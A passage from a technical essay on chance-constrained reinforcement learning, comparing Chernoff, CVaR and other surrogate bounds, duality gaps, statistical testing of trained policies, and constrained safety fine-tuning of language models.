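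The saving in memory does not survive the addition of a separate reward. Suppose the agent maximizes E[R] with a multiplier λ on the Chernoff constraint, and has already spent k. Its remaining penalty is

λ · e^(η(k − b)) · E[e^(η · remaining cost)].

Each unit already spent increases the effective multiplier by a factor of e^η, so the best action depends on k and the planner again needs the budget counter.

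The recursion is still useful in constrained problems. Without the minimum, it computes the Chernoff bound for a given memoryless policy while storing only one number per state and step. The version with the minimum shows whether any policy can meet the constraint at a given η, and none can if e^(−ηb) · W_0 exceeds δ at the starting state.

### Discounting and heavy tails

A discount factor γ multiplies the cost of step t by γ^t in the exponent, which has the same effect as replacing η with ηγ^t at that step. The recursion still works, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses it in a planning method for discounted costs. But the policy now has to depend on time, and it becomes less averse to risk as the episode goes on.

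For example, let η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent can either accept a certain cost of 6 or toss a coin for a cost of 0 or 10. The entropic risk of the coin toss is 6.20 at step 0, so the agent chooses the certain cost. If the same choice comes at step 10, the parameter has shrunk to about 0.035 and the entropic risk of the coin toss, in costs of that step, is 5.43. A plan made at the start therefore includes tossing the coin at step 10. If the agent recalculates at step 10 as though the episode were just beginning, it will choose the certain cost instead. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives an example with two travel routes in which the traveller's preference likewise changes only because time has passed. The chance constraint applies to the whole episode as seen from its start, so the agent should keep to the original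 plan.

The Chernoff bound fails more seriously when C has a heavy tail. If C has a log-normal distribution, E[e^(ηC)] is infinite for every η > 0, so the policy violates the Chernoff constraint however small its violation probability is. CVaR only requires C to have a finite mean.

This cannot happen in a finite MDP with a fixed number of steps, but a milder form of the problem can occur when the episode length is random. Suppose every step costs 1 and the episode continues after each step with probability 0.9. The exponential average is finite only for η below 0.105. With a budget of 50, the true violation probability is 0.6%, while the best hinge gives an upper bound of 1.5% and the best exponential gives 7.7%. At δ = 0.05, the policy therefore satisfies the CVaR constraint but violates the Chernoff constraint.

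Nemirovski and Shapiro encountered the log-normal problem in a test on investment returns, and avoided it by rounding each return down to one of finitely many values. This is safe because a lower return is worse. A cost would have to be rounded up instead, but a cost with an unbounded tail can exceed the largest value in any finite set. A designer would have to cap the cost and subtract from δ the probability that the cost exceeds the cap.

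### Ranking the bounds on one problem

Suppose an agent must commit in advance to n tasks. Each task fails independently with probability 0.1, and the probability of ten or more failures may not exceed 0.05. The cost C is the number of failures, so E[C] = 0.1n. The budget is 10. The table gives the largest n that each method allows.

| Method | What it uses | Largest n | True violation probability at that n |
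|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | The whole distribution | 56 | 4.9% |
| CVaR | The average excess over a hinge point | 51 | 2.8% |
| Chernoff | The average of e^(ηC) | 44 | 1.0% |
| Hoeffding | The mean and the range of each task's cost | 31 | 0.06% |
| Cantelli | The mean and the variance | 29 | 0.03% |
| Markov | The mean | 5 | 0 |

For CVaR, the best hinge point is h = 9. At n = 51 the CVaR is 9.89, and at n = 52 it is 10.01, just over the budget. For the Chernoff bound, the best steepness at n = 44 is η ≈ 0.97, which gives a bound of 0.0485 on the violation probability.

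Hoeffding's inequality is a looser version of the Chernoff bound. For each task, it replaces the average of e^(η · cost) with the upper limit e^(0.1η + η²/8), which holds for any cost between 0 and 1 whose average is 0.1. With the best η, the condition becomes 2(10 − 0.1n)²/n ≥ log 20.

Cantelli's inequality also fits the general scheme. Lecture slides from Stanford University's *Chance constrained optimization* square the hinge, then drop the flat part so that only the mean and variance remain. With the best scale, this gives

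P(C ≥ b) ≤ Var(C)/(Var(C) + (b − E[C])²)

whenever E[C] < b.

Whether Hoeffding or Cantelli allows more tasks depends on the problem. If each task fails with probability 0.01 instead, Hoeffding allows 59 tasks and Cantelli allows 277, because Hoeffding's bound does not use the variance, which is now smaller. The order of the first three rows does not change, since the hinge is always at least as tight as the exponential.

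These figures are for an agent that commits to a number of tasks in advance. An agent that observes each result can stop at the ninth failure, so it never violates the limit. With unlimited time, it completes 90 tasks on average, because one task in ten fails on average. That is 34 more than the best fixed commitment, while using the Chernoff bound instead of the exact calculation loses only 12. The stopping policy satisfies both the CVaR and the Chernoff constraints. Its cost is always 9, so its CVaR is 9, and its Chernoff bound at η = 3 is e^(−3), or 0.0498. It violates Markov's constraint, which limits the average cost to 0.5.

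Before looking for a sharper inequality, a designer should therefore check whether the policy can react to the cost so far. With unlimited time, the chance constraint does not limit the number of tasks, because the agent could continue forever in 5% of episodes. The CVaR constraint limits the average cost to 9.05, which allows 90.5 tasks.

### How much the bounds give up in static problems

Published comparisons mostly concern problems with a single decision. For example, Nemirovski and Shapiro divided one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets to maximize the profit level that the portfolio would fall below with probability at most 5%. Using their version of the Chernoff constraint, which they call the Bernstein approximation, they found a portfolio with a profit level of 5.86%. In 10,000 simulations, its profit fell below that level only 0.2% of the time.

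They then deliberately loosened the bound by setting the nominal risk to 30% instead of 5%. The level rose to 6.89%, and the portfolio missed it in 4.3% of simulations, with an upper confidence limit of 5.0%. They estimated that no portfolio could reach more than 7.99%, so tuning recovered nearly half of the possible loss. As with a tuned expected-cost limit, the evidence for safety then comes from the simulations rather than the inequality.

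The slides from Stanford University compare the hinge with the squared hinge on a linear problem with five variables and ten random constraints, all of which had to hold with probability 0.9. On 10,000 fresh samples, the constraints held 96% of the time for both solutions, and the objective was 3.60 for the hinge and 3.43 for the squared hinge. Replacing the random quantities with their averages gave an objective of 7.98, but all ten constraints held together in only 3% of samples. According to the slides, a reliability target such as 99.9% is meaningless unless the designer is sure about the tails of the distribution. This applies to exact calculations as well as bounds.

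### A CVaR constraint still needs a budget counter

In an MDP, a hinge constraint with fixed h limits an expected terminal cost, max(0, C − h)/δ. The planner can include it in the linear program only if the state tracks the cost so far. For the chance constraint, the state must count cost up to b. If costs are nonnegative, the hinge constraint requires counting only up to h, because each unit of cost beyond h adds one unit to the excess and can be treated as an ordinary step cost. Since h is below b, each linear program is no larger than the one for the chance constraint. But the planner has to solve one for every h it considers, and the best reward is never higher than under the chance constraint. In a small problem with a known model, replacing the chance constraint with CVaR therefore brings little benefit if the aim is only to limit how often episodes reach the budget.

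*A dynamic analytic method for risk-aware controlled martingale problems* (Isohätälä and Haskell, 2020) gives a similar formulation in continuous time for general risk functions. Its variables describe how the joint distribution of the state and the accumulated cost changes over time. The constraints on this distribution are linear even when the risk function is not. There is an optimal control that depends only on the state, the accumulated cost and the time.

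Some methods avoid the counter by applying CVaR recursively to the immediate outcome plus the risk of what follows. Marthe and colleagues object that this optimizes a different quantity, which is usually a poor approximation of the intended one and is harder to interpret because it does not depend only on the distribution of the total outcome.

CVaR also limits how bad the worst episodes are, which a chance constraint does not. In training, it distinguishes a narrow violation from a disastrous one, whereas the indicator has the same value for both.

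### Choosing the hinge point can create a duality gap

For a fixed η or a fixed h, the surrogate limits the expected value of a function of C. Like the violation probability, this expectation is linear in the trajectory probabilities, so a mixed policy's value is the average of its components' values. The finite problem with a counter has no duality gap.

Under the CVaR constraint, however, the best hinge point h is chosen separately for each policy. Each h defines a half-space of trajectory distributions, and a policy is feasible if its distribution lies in at least one of these half-spaces. The feasible set is therefore a union of half-spaces, which is generally not convex.

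A random mixture of two policies can violate a CVaR limit that both policies satisfy. For example, let δ = 0.05 and let the limit be 5. The first policy always costs 5, so its CVaR is 5. The second costs 10 with probability 0.025 and nothing otherwise. Half of its worst 5% of episodes cost 10 and half cost nothing, so its CVaR is also 5. If a fair coin selects the policy before each episode, the cost is 10 with probability 0.0125 and 5 with probability 0.5. The worst 5% of episodes then consist of 1.25% at a cost of 10 and 3.75% at a cost of 5, so the mixture's CVaR is 6.25, which exceeds the limit.

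The first policy attains its CVaR at h = 5 and the second at h = 0, so no single hinge point gives both CVaRs. In general, the CVaR of a mixture is at least the average of its components' CVaRs, and the same is true of EVaR. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for the long-run distribution of single-step costs. If each action of the optimal deterministic policy is strictly better than the alternatives, every randomized policy close enough to it has a higher CVaR.

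This loss of convexity can cause a large duality gap. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with no reward or cost and a risky action with reward 1 and cost 10. The constraint is CVaR ≤ 5 with δ = 0.05. If the agent takes the risky action with probability q, its CVaR is 200q for q up to 0.05 and 10 for larger q. The best feasible policy therefore has q = 0.025 and an expected reward of 0.025.

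The Lagrangian is

q − λ(CVaR − 5),

which is convex in q, so its maximum is at an endpoint. It equals 5λ at q = 0 and 1 − 5λ at q = 1. These are equal at λ = 0.1, where both are 0.5. The dual value is therefore 0.5, twenty times the true optimum, even though the agent may randomize freely and Slater's condition holds.

The original chance constraint, P(C ≥ 5) ≤ 0.05, has no duality gap in this problem, since its optimum and dual value are both 0.05. The surrogate creates the gap. A multiplier method that optimizes both the hinge point and the policy at each λ will jump between always safe and always risky, and mixing the policies it visits does not help. An equal mixture attains the surrogate's dual value of 0.5 but violates the CVaR limit, and the cost reaches 5 in half of all episodes.

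The remedy is to fix h, solve the resulting problem with a linear program or a multiplier, and compare the results for different values of h. At h = 0, the example's constraint becomes 200q ≤ 5, and the dual value is the correct 0.025. With nonnegative whole-number costs, only the hinge points 0, 1, …, b − 1 matter, so b linear programs solve the CVaR-constrained problem exactly. For the Chernoff constraint, η is continuous, but every value the planner tries gives a policy that satisfies the original chance constraint. Chow and colleagues train the hinge point together with the policy and the multiplier, so they prove convergence only to a local optimum.

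### Why CVaR is convex in ordinary programs

Textbooks recommend CVaR precisely because it is convex, and the example does not contradict them. The usual statement is about averaging *costs*. If X and Y are the random costs of two plans, then

CVaR(X/2 + Y/2) ≤ CVaR(X)/2 + CVaR(Y)/2.

An investor can average costs in this way by putting half the money into each of two portfolios. If the agent could likewise carry out half of each of the two policies above, the cost would be 7.5 with probability 0.025 and 2.5 otherwise, and the CVaR would be 5, which is within the limit.

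Tossing a coin between two policies averages the *distributions* instead. Each episode has the full cost of one policy or the other. For example, a drone that chooses at random between two routes uses the energy of the route it flies, not the average of the two. Nemirovski and Shapiro assume that the constraint function is convex in the decision for every outcome of the randomness, which allows the first kind of averaging, but the cost of an MDP trajectory is generally not convex in the action probabilities.

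The distinction also explains why Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis could prove strong duality with CVaR constraints for one-time decisions. In their model, the risk measure applies to an average over one part of the randomness, given the other part. A decision rule can act differently on different values of the first part, and this averages the performance itself, as the investor does. They consider this inner average indispensable and give counterexamples for models without it.

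### Duality for each parameter value

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) fixes the parameter first. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and entropic risk. Each is defined by optimizing over one auxiliary number, which for CVaR is the hinge point.

Their risk measure applies to the reward or cost of single steps, not to the total over an episode. For CVaR, this means replacing the cost c(s, a) of each step with

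h + max(0, c(s, a) − h)/δ.

For a fixed h, this is another bounded step cost, so the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP that needs no budget counter. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues then gives strong duality under Slater's condition. To optimize over h too, Lee and colleagues assume that Slater's condition holds throughout a range of h that contains the best value. The algorithm trains a policy with any standard method for the current h and λ, then adjusts both by gradient steps. Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality holds without further conditions.

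The one-choice example shows that it does not, if "full" means that a single multiplier must work while the policy and h vary together. Repeating the choice forever in a one-state problem gives the same distribution of step costs, the same CVaR and, with the reward averaged per step, the same gap of 0.475. The paper's order of optimization, with h on the outside, avoids the gap.

Applying CVaR to individual steps instead of totals matters more for anyone who wants a chance constraint, because a per-step CVaR depends only on the occupancy measure. It therefore cannot distinguish the two policies in the ten-step example, which share an occupancy measure but have violation probabilities of 65.1% and 10%. The method suits limits on severity at individual steps, such as limits on a robot's speed. Lee and colleagues emphasize its sensitivity to rare bad steps far in the future.

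They tested it on simulated robots with noise added to the actions. In four navigation tasks, the average cost over the last ten evaluation episodes was zero, while an unconstrained learner's average was between 38 and 207. The effect on reward varied widely. Reward fell from 24.29 to 2.58 in one task and by about 35 to 38% in two others, but rose from 0.93 to 2.42 in the object-pushing task. Ten episodes are too few to establish a small violation probability, since a policy that fails in a quarter of episodes would still complete ten without failing about 6% of the time.

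### Stochastic dominance as a convex alternative

A designer can restore convexity by requiring the hinge constraint to hold at *every* hinge point instead of at one. Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, do this with a benchmark, a random cost Y whose distribution the designer considers acceptable. For costs, the requirement is

E[max(0, C − h)] ≤ E[max(0, Y − h)] for every h in the range of Y.

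This stochastic-dominance constraint means that no decision-maker whose dislike of cost is increasing and convex would prefer the benchmark to the policy. Each h again gives a half-space, but the policy must now lie in their intersection, which is convex.

Haskell and Jain apply the constraint to the long-run distribution of step rewards, where it is linear in the occupancy measure, and solve the problem as a linear program. In the dual, a function replaces the single multiplier. For rewards, this function is increasing and concave and acts as a utility. Solving the program determines it from the benchmark, so the designer does not have to specify one. For a cumulative cost, the same inequalities are linear in the distribution of the total cost, so they fit into the linear program with a budget counter. If the costs and benchmark are integers, one row for each integer h is enough. The policy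 satisfies the chance constraint whenever the benchmark passes the hinge test at some h below b.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark. In the earlier example, one policy always costs 5 and the other costs 10 with probability 0.025. Using the first policy as the benchmark excludes the second, which sometimes costs more than 5. Using the second as the benchmark excludes the first, because its average cost is 5 and the benchmark's is only 0.25. Since the constraint is convex, a benchmark that admits both policies must also admit every mixture of them. The worst mixture, with about 97% of the weight on the second policy, has a CVaR of 7.44, so the benchmark's CVaR must be at least 7.44, even though each policy alone has a CVaR of 5.

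## Choosing a formulation and checking the trained policy

The methods described so far solve different problems, so a designer has to decide what to limit before choosing a method. Five properties of the application largely determine the choice, and each one narrows the options for the next.

### From the application to the constraint

The choice of constraint depends first on whether spending below the budget does any damage and whether a large overshoot is worse than a small one. Both are true of a delivery fleet's fuel bill, so an expected-cost constraint fits. The drone's battery needs a chance constraint because unused charge has no value after landing and an empty battery cannot get any emptier. A drug dose is often a mixed case, doing little harm below the toxic level and more with each extra unit above it. CVaR suits such cases because it limits the severity of overshoots as well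 as their frequency.

Next, the designer should decide whether the policy's actions may depend on the cost accumulated so far in the episode. This memory doesn't increase the achievable reward under an expected-cost constraint, but it can increase it substantially under a limit on the worst episodes. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares the best policies with and without memory in a ten-step problem with four states and a cost limit of 15. When the limit applied to the average cost of all episodes, both policies achieved a reward of 15.00. When it applied to the average cost of the worst half of episodes, the reward was 12.07 without memory and 14.40 with it. For the worst tenth, the reward was 9.40 without memory and 13.93 with it.

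A policy with memory may still need a coin toss before the episode to reach the dual value. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that repeats one task thousands of times, but not for a patient whose treatment depends on the toss. A designer who rules it out can keep the safer of the two policies that the bisection method returns. If that policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ and has violation probability p ≤ δ, then by weak duality its reward is at most λ(δ − p) below the optimum. This bound is small when wind or other noise makes p vary smoothly with λ, but in the ten-step example, giving up the coin toss means losing the entire reward.

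The method then depends on what the designer has to work with. If the transitions are known and the budget-augmented state space is small enough, the linear program or the bisection gives an essentially exact answer. If only a simulator is available, the designer can train on violations directly, preferably starting from a cautious policy, or on an expected-cost surrogate. If there is only logged data, a conservative surrogate is usually the practical choice, and the designer may be unable to test the policy on new episodes until the system is in use.

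Finally, how much of this is practical depends on δ. When δ is very small, training batches rarely contain a violation and Markov's inequality allows almost no expected cost, so building a model becomes worthwhile. The designer should also derive δ from the number of episodes in use, since a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day at δ = 0.001 can lose an average of one drone a day.

The table compares the options for finite problems with nonnegative costs.

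| Formulation | What it guarantees | Duality gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, E[C] ≤ d | Average cost within d | None | Many episodes may exceed the budget |
| Chance constraint, memoryless policy | P(C ≥ b) ≤ δ | Possible, sometimes large | Lost reward; a multiplier may miss the optimum |
| Chance constraint, budget in the state, randomizing allowed | P(C ≥ b) ≤ δ | None | Larger model; risk concentrated in a few episodes |
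| Markov or union bound | P(C ≥ b) ≤ δ | None for the surrogate | Often a large loss of reward |
| Chernoff or CVaR with a fixed parameter, budget in the state | P(C ≥ b) ≤ δ | None for the surrogate | A counter, plus a search over the parameter |
| CVaR, hinge point below b chosen with the policy | P(C ≥ b) ≤ δ, and a limit on severity | Possible even with mixing | Multiplier methods can fail |
| Expected cost, with d tuned by testing | Only what the final test supports | None at each d | Repeated training and a fresh test |

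Among the surrogates, CVaR is the tightest and Markov's inequality generally the loosest.

### Testing on fresh episodes

These guarantees hold for exact solutions of a correct model. Training is approximate, so the finished policy still needs a test that counts the episodes in which C ≥ b. Checking the surrogate instead can reject a safe policy, and can pass an unsafe one if training discounted the costs or smoothed the indicator. The test should use new, independent episodes and run the policy exactly as it will run in use.

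If a policy violates the limit in an episode with probability p, it completes n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.05 and n = 59 this is 0.0485, so a policy that violates the limit in at least 5% of episodes has less than a 5% chance of completing 59 without a violation. In this sense, 59 clean episodes support δ = 0.05 at 95% confidence. The probability that a policy that passes is safe may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many of the tested policies are unsafe. For δ = 0.001 the test needs 2,995 clean episodes, and for any small δ it needs about 3/δ.

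When k of the n episodes are violations, the Clopper–Pearson bound generalizes this calculation. For an error rate ε, such as 0.05, the upper bound on the violation probability is the value p that solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} (n choose i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = ε.

The upper bound on the violation probability is the value of p at which k or fewer violations in n episodes would occur with probability exactly ε. Software computes it as the 1 − ε quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The policy passes if the bound is at most δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, one violation raises the required number of episodes from 59 to 93, two raise it to 124, and five to 208. For the same ε and δ = 0.001, one violation raises it to about 4,740.

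The evaluator has to fix n in advance. Suppose the evaluator runs 59 episodes and, if there is exactly one violation, runs 34 more and applies the 93-episode rule. A policy with a 5% violation rate then passes 7.5% of the time.

Testing with the minimum number of episodes also rejects many policies that satisfy the constraint. A policy with a true violation rate of 3% passes the 59-episode test for δ = 0.05 only 17% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, the test allows up to 38 violations, and the same policy passes about 94% of the time.

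For a limit of one in a million, direct testing would take three million episodes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this number for language models with importance sampling, the reweighting technique mentioned earlier. The method alters the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, then samples from this unsafe version instead of a modified simulator. However, the binomial bound does not apply to weighted samples, and the estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of failure.

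### Two mistakes that invalidate the test

The test becomes unreliable if its episodes are also used to choose among candidates. Suppose a designer trains 20 policies, each with a violation rate of exactly 5%, and runs each for 59 episodes. The chance that at least one has no violations is 63%, and the designer will pick that one. To avoid this, the designer can choose a candidate on one set of episodes and test only that candidate on another. Alternatively, the designer can divide the test's 5% error rate among the 20 candidates, but each then needs 117 episodes without a violation instead of 59.

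*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds this separation into a method for fine-tuning language models. The method trains on one part of the data under a pessimistic cost limit, then uses the other part to compute a confidence bound. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Retraining and then reusing the same test data would bring back the selection problem.

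In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. By the rule above, it takes at least 29 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. These trials resampled their training data, so they may not have been fully independent.

Their test limits the *average* cost and uses Student's t-test, which can fail badly on violation counts. If 20 episodes contain no violations, the sample mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero. The Clopper–Pearson bound for the same 20 episodes is 13.9%.

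The other mistake is to test a single draw from a mixed policy when the deployed system will draw again before every episode. In the ten-step example, the mixed policy violates the limit in 10% of episodes, so it should fail a test for δ = 0.05. An evaluator who draws one policy and runs it 59 times has a 90% chance of getting the always-safe policy, seeing no violations and approving the system. If the evaluator draws again before every episode, the chance of seeing no violations is 0.9^59, or about 0.2%. A designer who will deploy a single draw should instead test that draw.

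If a system keeps adjusting its multiplier in use, its past violations affect its next episode, so consecutive episodes are not independent as the binomial bound assumes. The evaluator can instead restart the whole system many times and count one episode, chosen in advance, from each run.

### Tuning the surrogate with back-offs

A conservative surrogate usually leaves part of the allowed violation probability unused, and testing lets a designer recover some of it. In back-off tuning, the designer adds a safety margin to the constraint, trains a policy and measures its violations. The designer then increases the margin if the measured bound on the violation probability exceeds δ, and reduces it if the bound is well below δ.

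Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) did this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* for a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a natural colorant. The policy controlled the light and the inflow of nitrate. The nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass had fixed upper limits at every time step, and the policy had to meet all these limits together with 99% probability, at 99% confidence.

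They first trained a recurrent network without margins and simulated it 500 times. For each limit and time step, the initial margin was the difference between a high quantile of the constrained quantity and its average. They then multiplied all the margins by a common factor, which they chose by bisection. In each round, they retrained the network from the previous policy and computed a Clopper–Pearson bound from 500 simulations. The final policy produced a concentration of 0.159, about 8% less than the 0.172 produced by the policy without margins, but that policy broke both limits.

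The sample size made the search stricter than necessary. With 500 simulations, the lower bound on the probability of meeting the limits is 0.991 with no violations and 0.987 with one, so only a policy with no violations passes. A policy with a violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% allowed, would fail about 39% of the time, and the search would then increase the margins. An unsafe policy has up to a 1% chance of passing in each round, and the algorithm allows 100 rounds, so the final policy needs another test on new episodes.

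A designer can use the same search to tune the limit d of an expected-cost surrogate, starting from d = δb. Bisection relies on the violation rate rising with d, but differences between training runs can give a larger d a lower violation rate.

A newer approach calculates the margin instead of searching for it. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, study policies that choose both a patient's treatment and the time of the next check. They prove that sufficiently strict constraints at the checks also keep the patient safe between them, with high probability, and they give finite-sample guarantees for learning from logged treatment data. In their experiments, adaptive timing improved both safety and treatment compared with evenly spaced checks. In testing, too, an evaluator who records the state only when the controller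 acts can miss violations that occur between actions.

### When deployment conditions differ

Suppose a drone runs out of charge on 40% of flights in strong wind and never in calm weather. If 2% of flights at the test site have strong wind, the violation rate there is 0.8%, and with enough flights the drone passes a test that the rate is at most δ = 0.01. At a site where 20% of flights have strong wind, the rate is 8%. More flights at the test site would only make the estimate of 0.8% more precise.

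If an evaluator reports a separate violation rate for each kind of weather, an operator can recombine the rates for a new site, as long as no new kind of weather occurs there. More generally, if no event's probability differs by more than η between test and deployment, the violation probability can rise by at most η. For δ = 0.001, this bound is useful only if test and deployment conditions match extremely closely.

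A simulated test also depends on its simulator. The bioreactor's guarantee covers the initial conditions and the 10% uncertainty in certain growth parameters that Petsagkourakis and colleagues assumed, but not errors in the growth equations. For language models, Chittepu and colleagues (2025) assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as training prompts. They acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

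### Fine-tuning language models

In fine-tuning a language model for safety, one episode is usually a prompt and the model's response. A cost model trained on human judgments scores how harmful the response is, and a score above zero counts as unsafe. Safe RLHF, a common method based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a multiplier to limit the average score.

Because scores can be negative, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their tests on Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF brought the average score to −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but 23% of responses were still unsafe. Their method, which penalizes only positive scores, reduced this share to 8.5%. It also lowered the average to −12.43,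 so a stricter limit on the average might have achieved part of the improvement.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, ran a better-controlled comparison, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds per method and the same reward and cost models. Safe RLHF had to lower the average cost from about zero in the starting model to −10. The alternatives had to lower the quantiles of the starting model's cost distribution by a weighted total of 10. Putting the weight on the worst responses gives a limit similar to CVaR. The closest match to a chance constraint puts all the weight on one quantile, because limiting a quantile of the cost is equivalent to limiting the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold.

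The starting model gave safe responses to 55% of test prompts, Safe RLHF to 93% and the CVaR version to 97%. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so a lower average cost did not mean fewer unsafe responses. The CVaR version was also less helpful, as measured by the reward model. A version that gave exponentially more weight to worse responses reached 96% with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

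The single-quantile version did worst, at 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, possibly because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Neither this version nor the equally weighted one, at 92%, consistently produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF, although the paper concludes that its methods do.

These percentages come from the same cost model that guided the training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. This 3.7-point gap was smaller than the differences between seeds. The study supports giving more weight to the worst responses, but it does not show that a chance constraint has an advantage.

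*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) imposes an explicit chance constraint on increases in the model's loss on safe reference responses, rather than on harmful responses. Across 5,000 prompts, each with a safe reference response, fine-tuning may raise the loss by more than 0.1 on at most 5%. An increase of 0.1 makes the reference response about 10% less likely. Training uses a hinge surrogate for this constraint. With the paper's settings the hinge point is zero, so the surrogate amounts to Markov's inequality applied to the increases, with decreases counted as zero.

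In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using data in which half of the examples were harmful. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses to 35.0% of held-out harmful prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 54.6%, while the constrained method left it at 34.0%. Classification accuracy was 95.7% with the constrained method and 97.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. The constrained method preserved the model's earlier level of safety, but its 5% limit did not mean that only 5% of responses were harmful. The main baselines did not include a version of the same method that limited the average instead, so the results do not show how much the chance constraint itself contributed.
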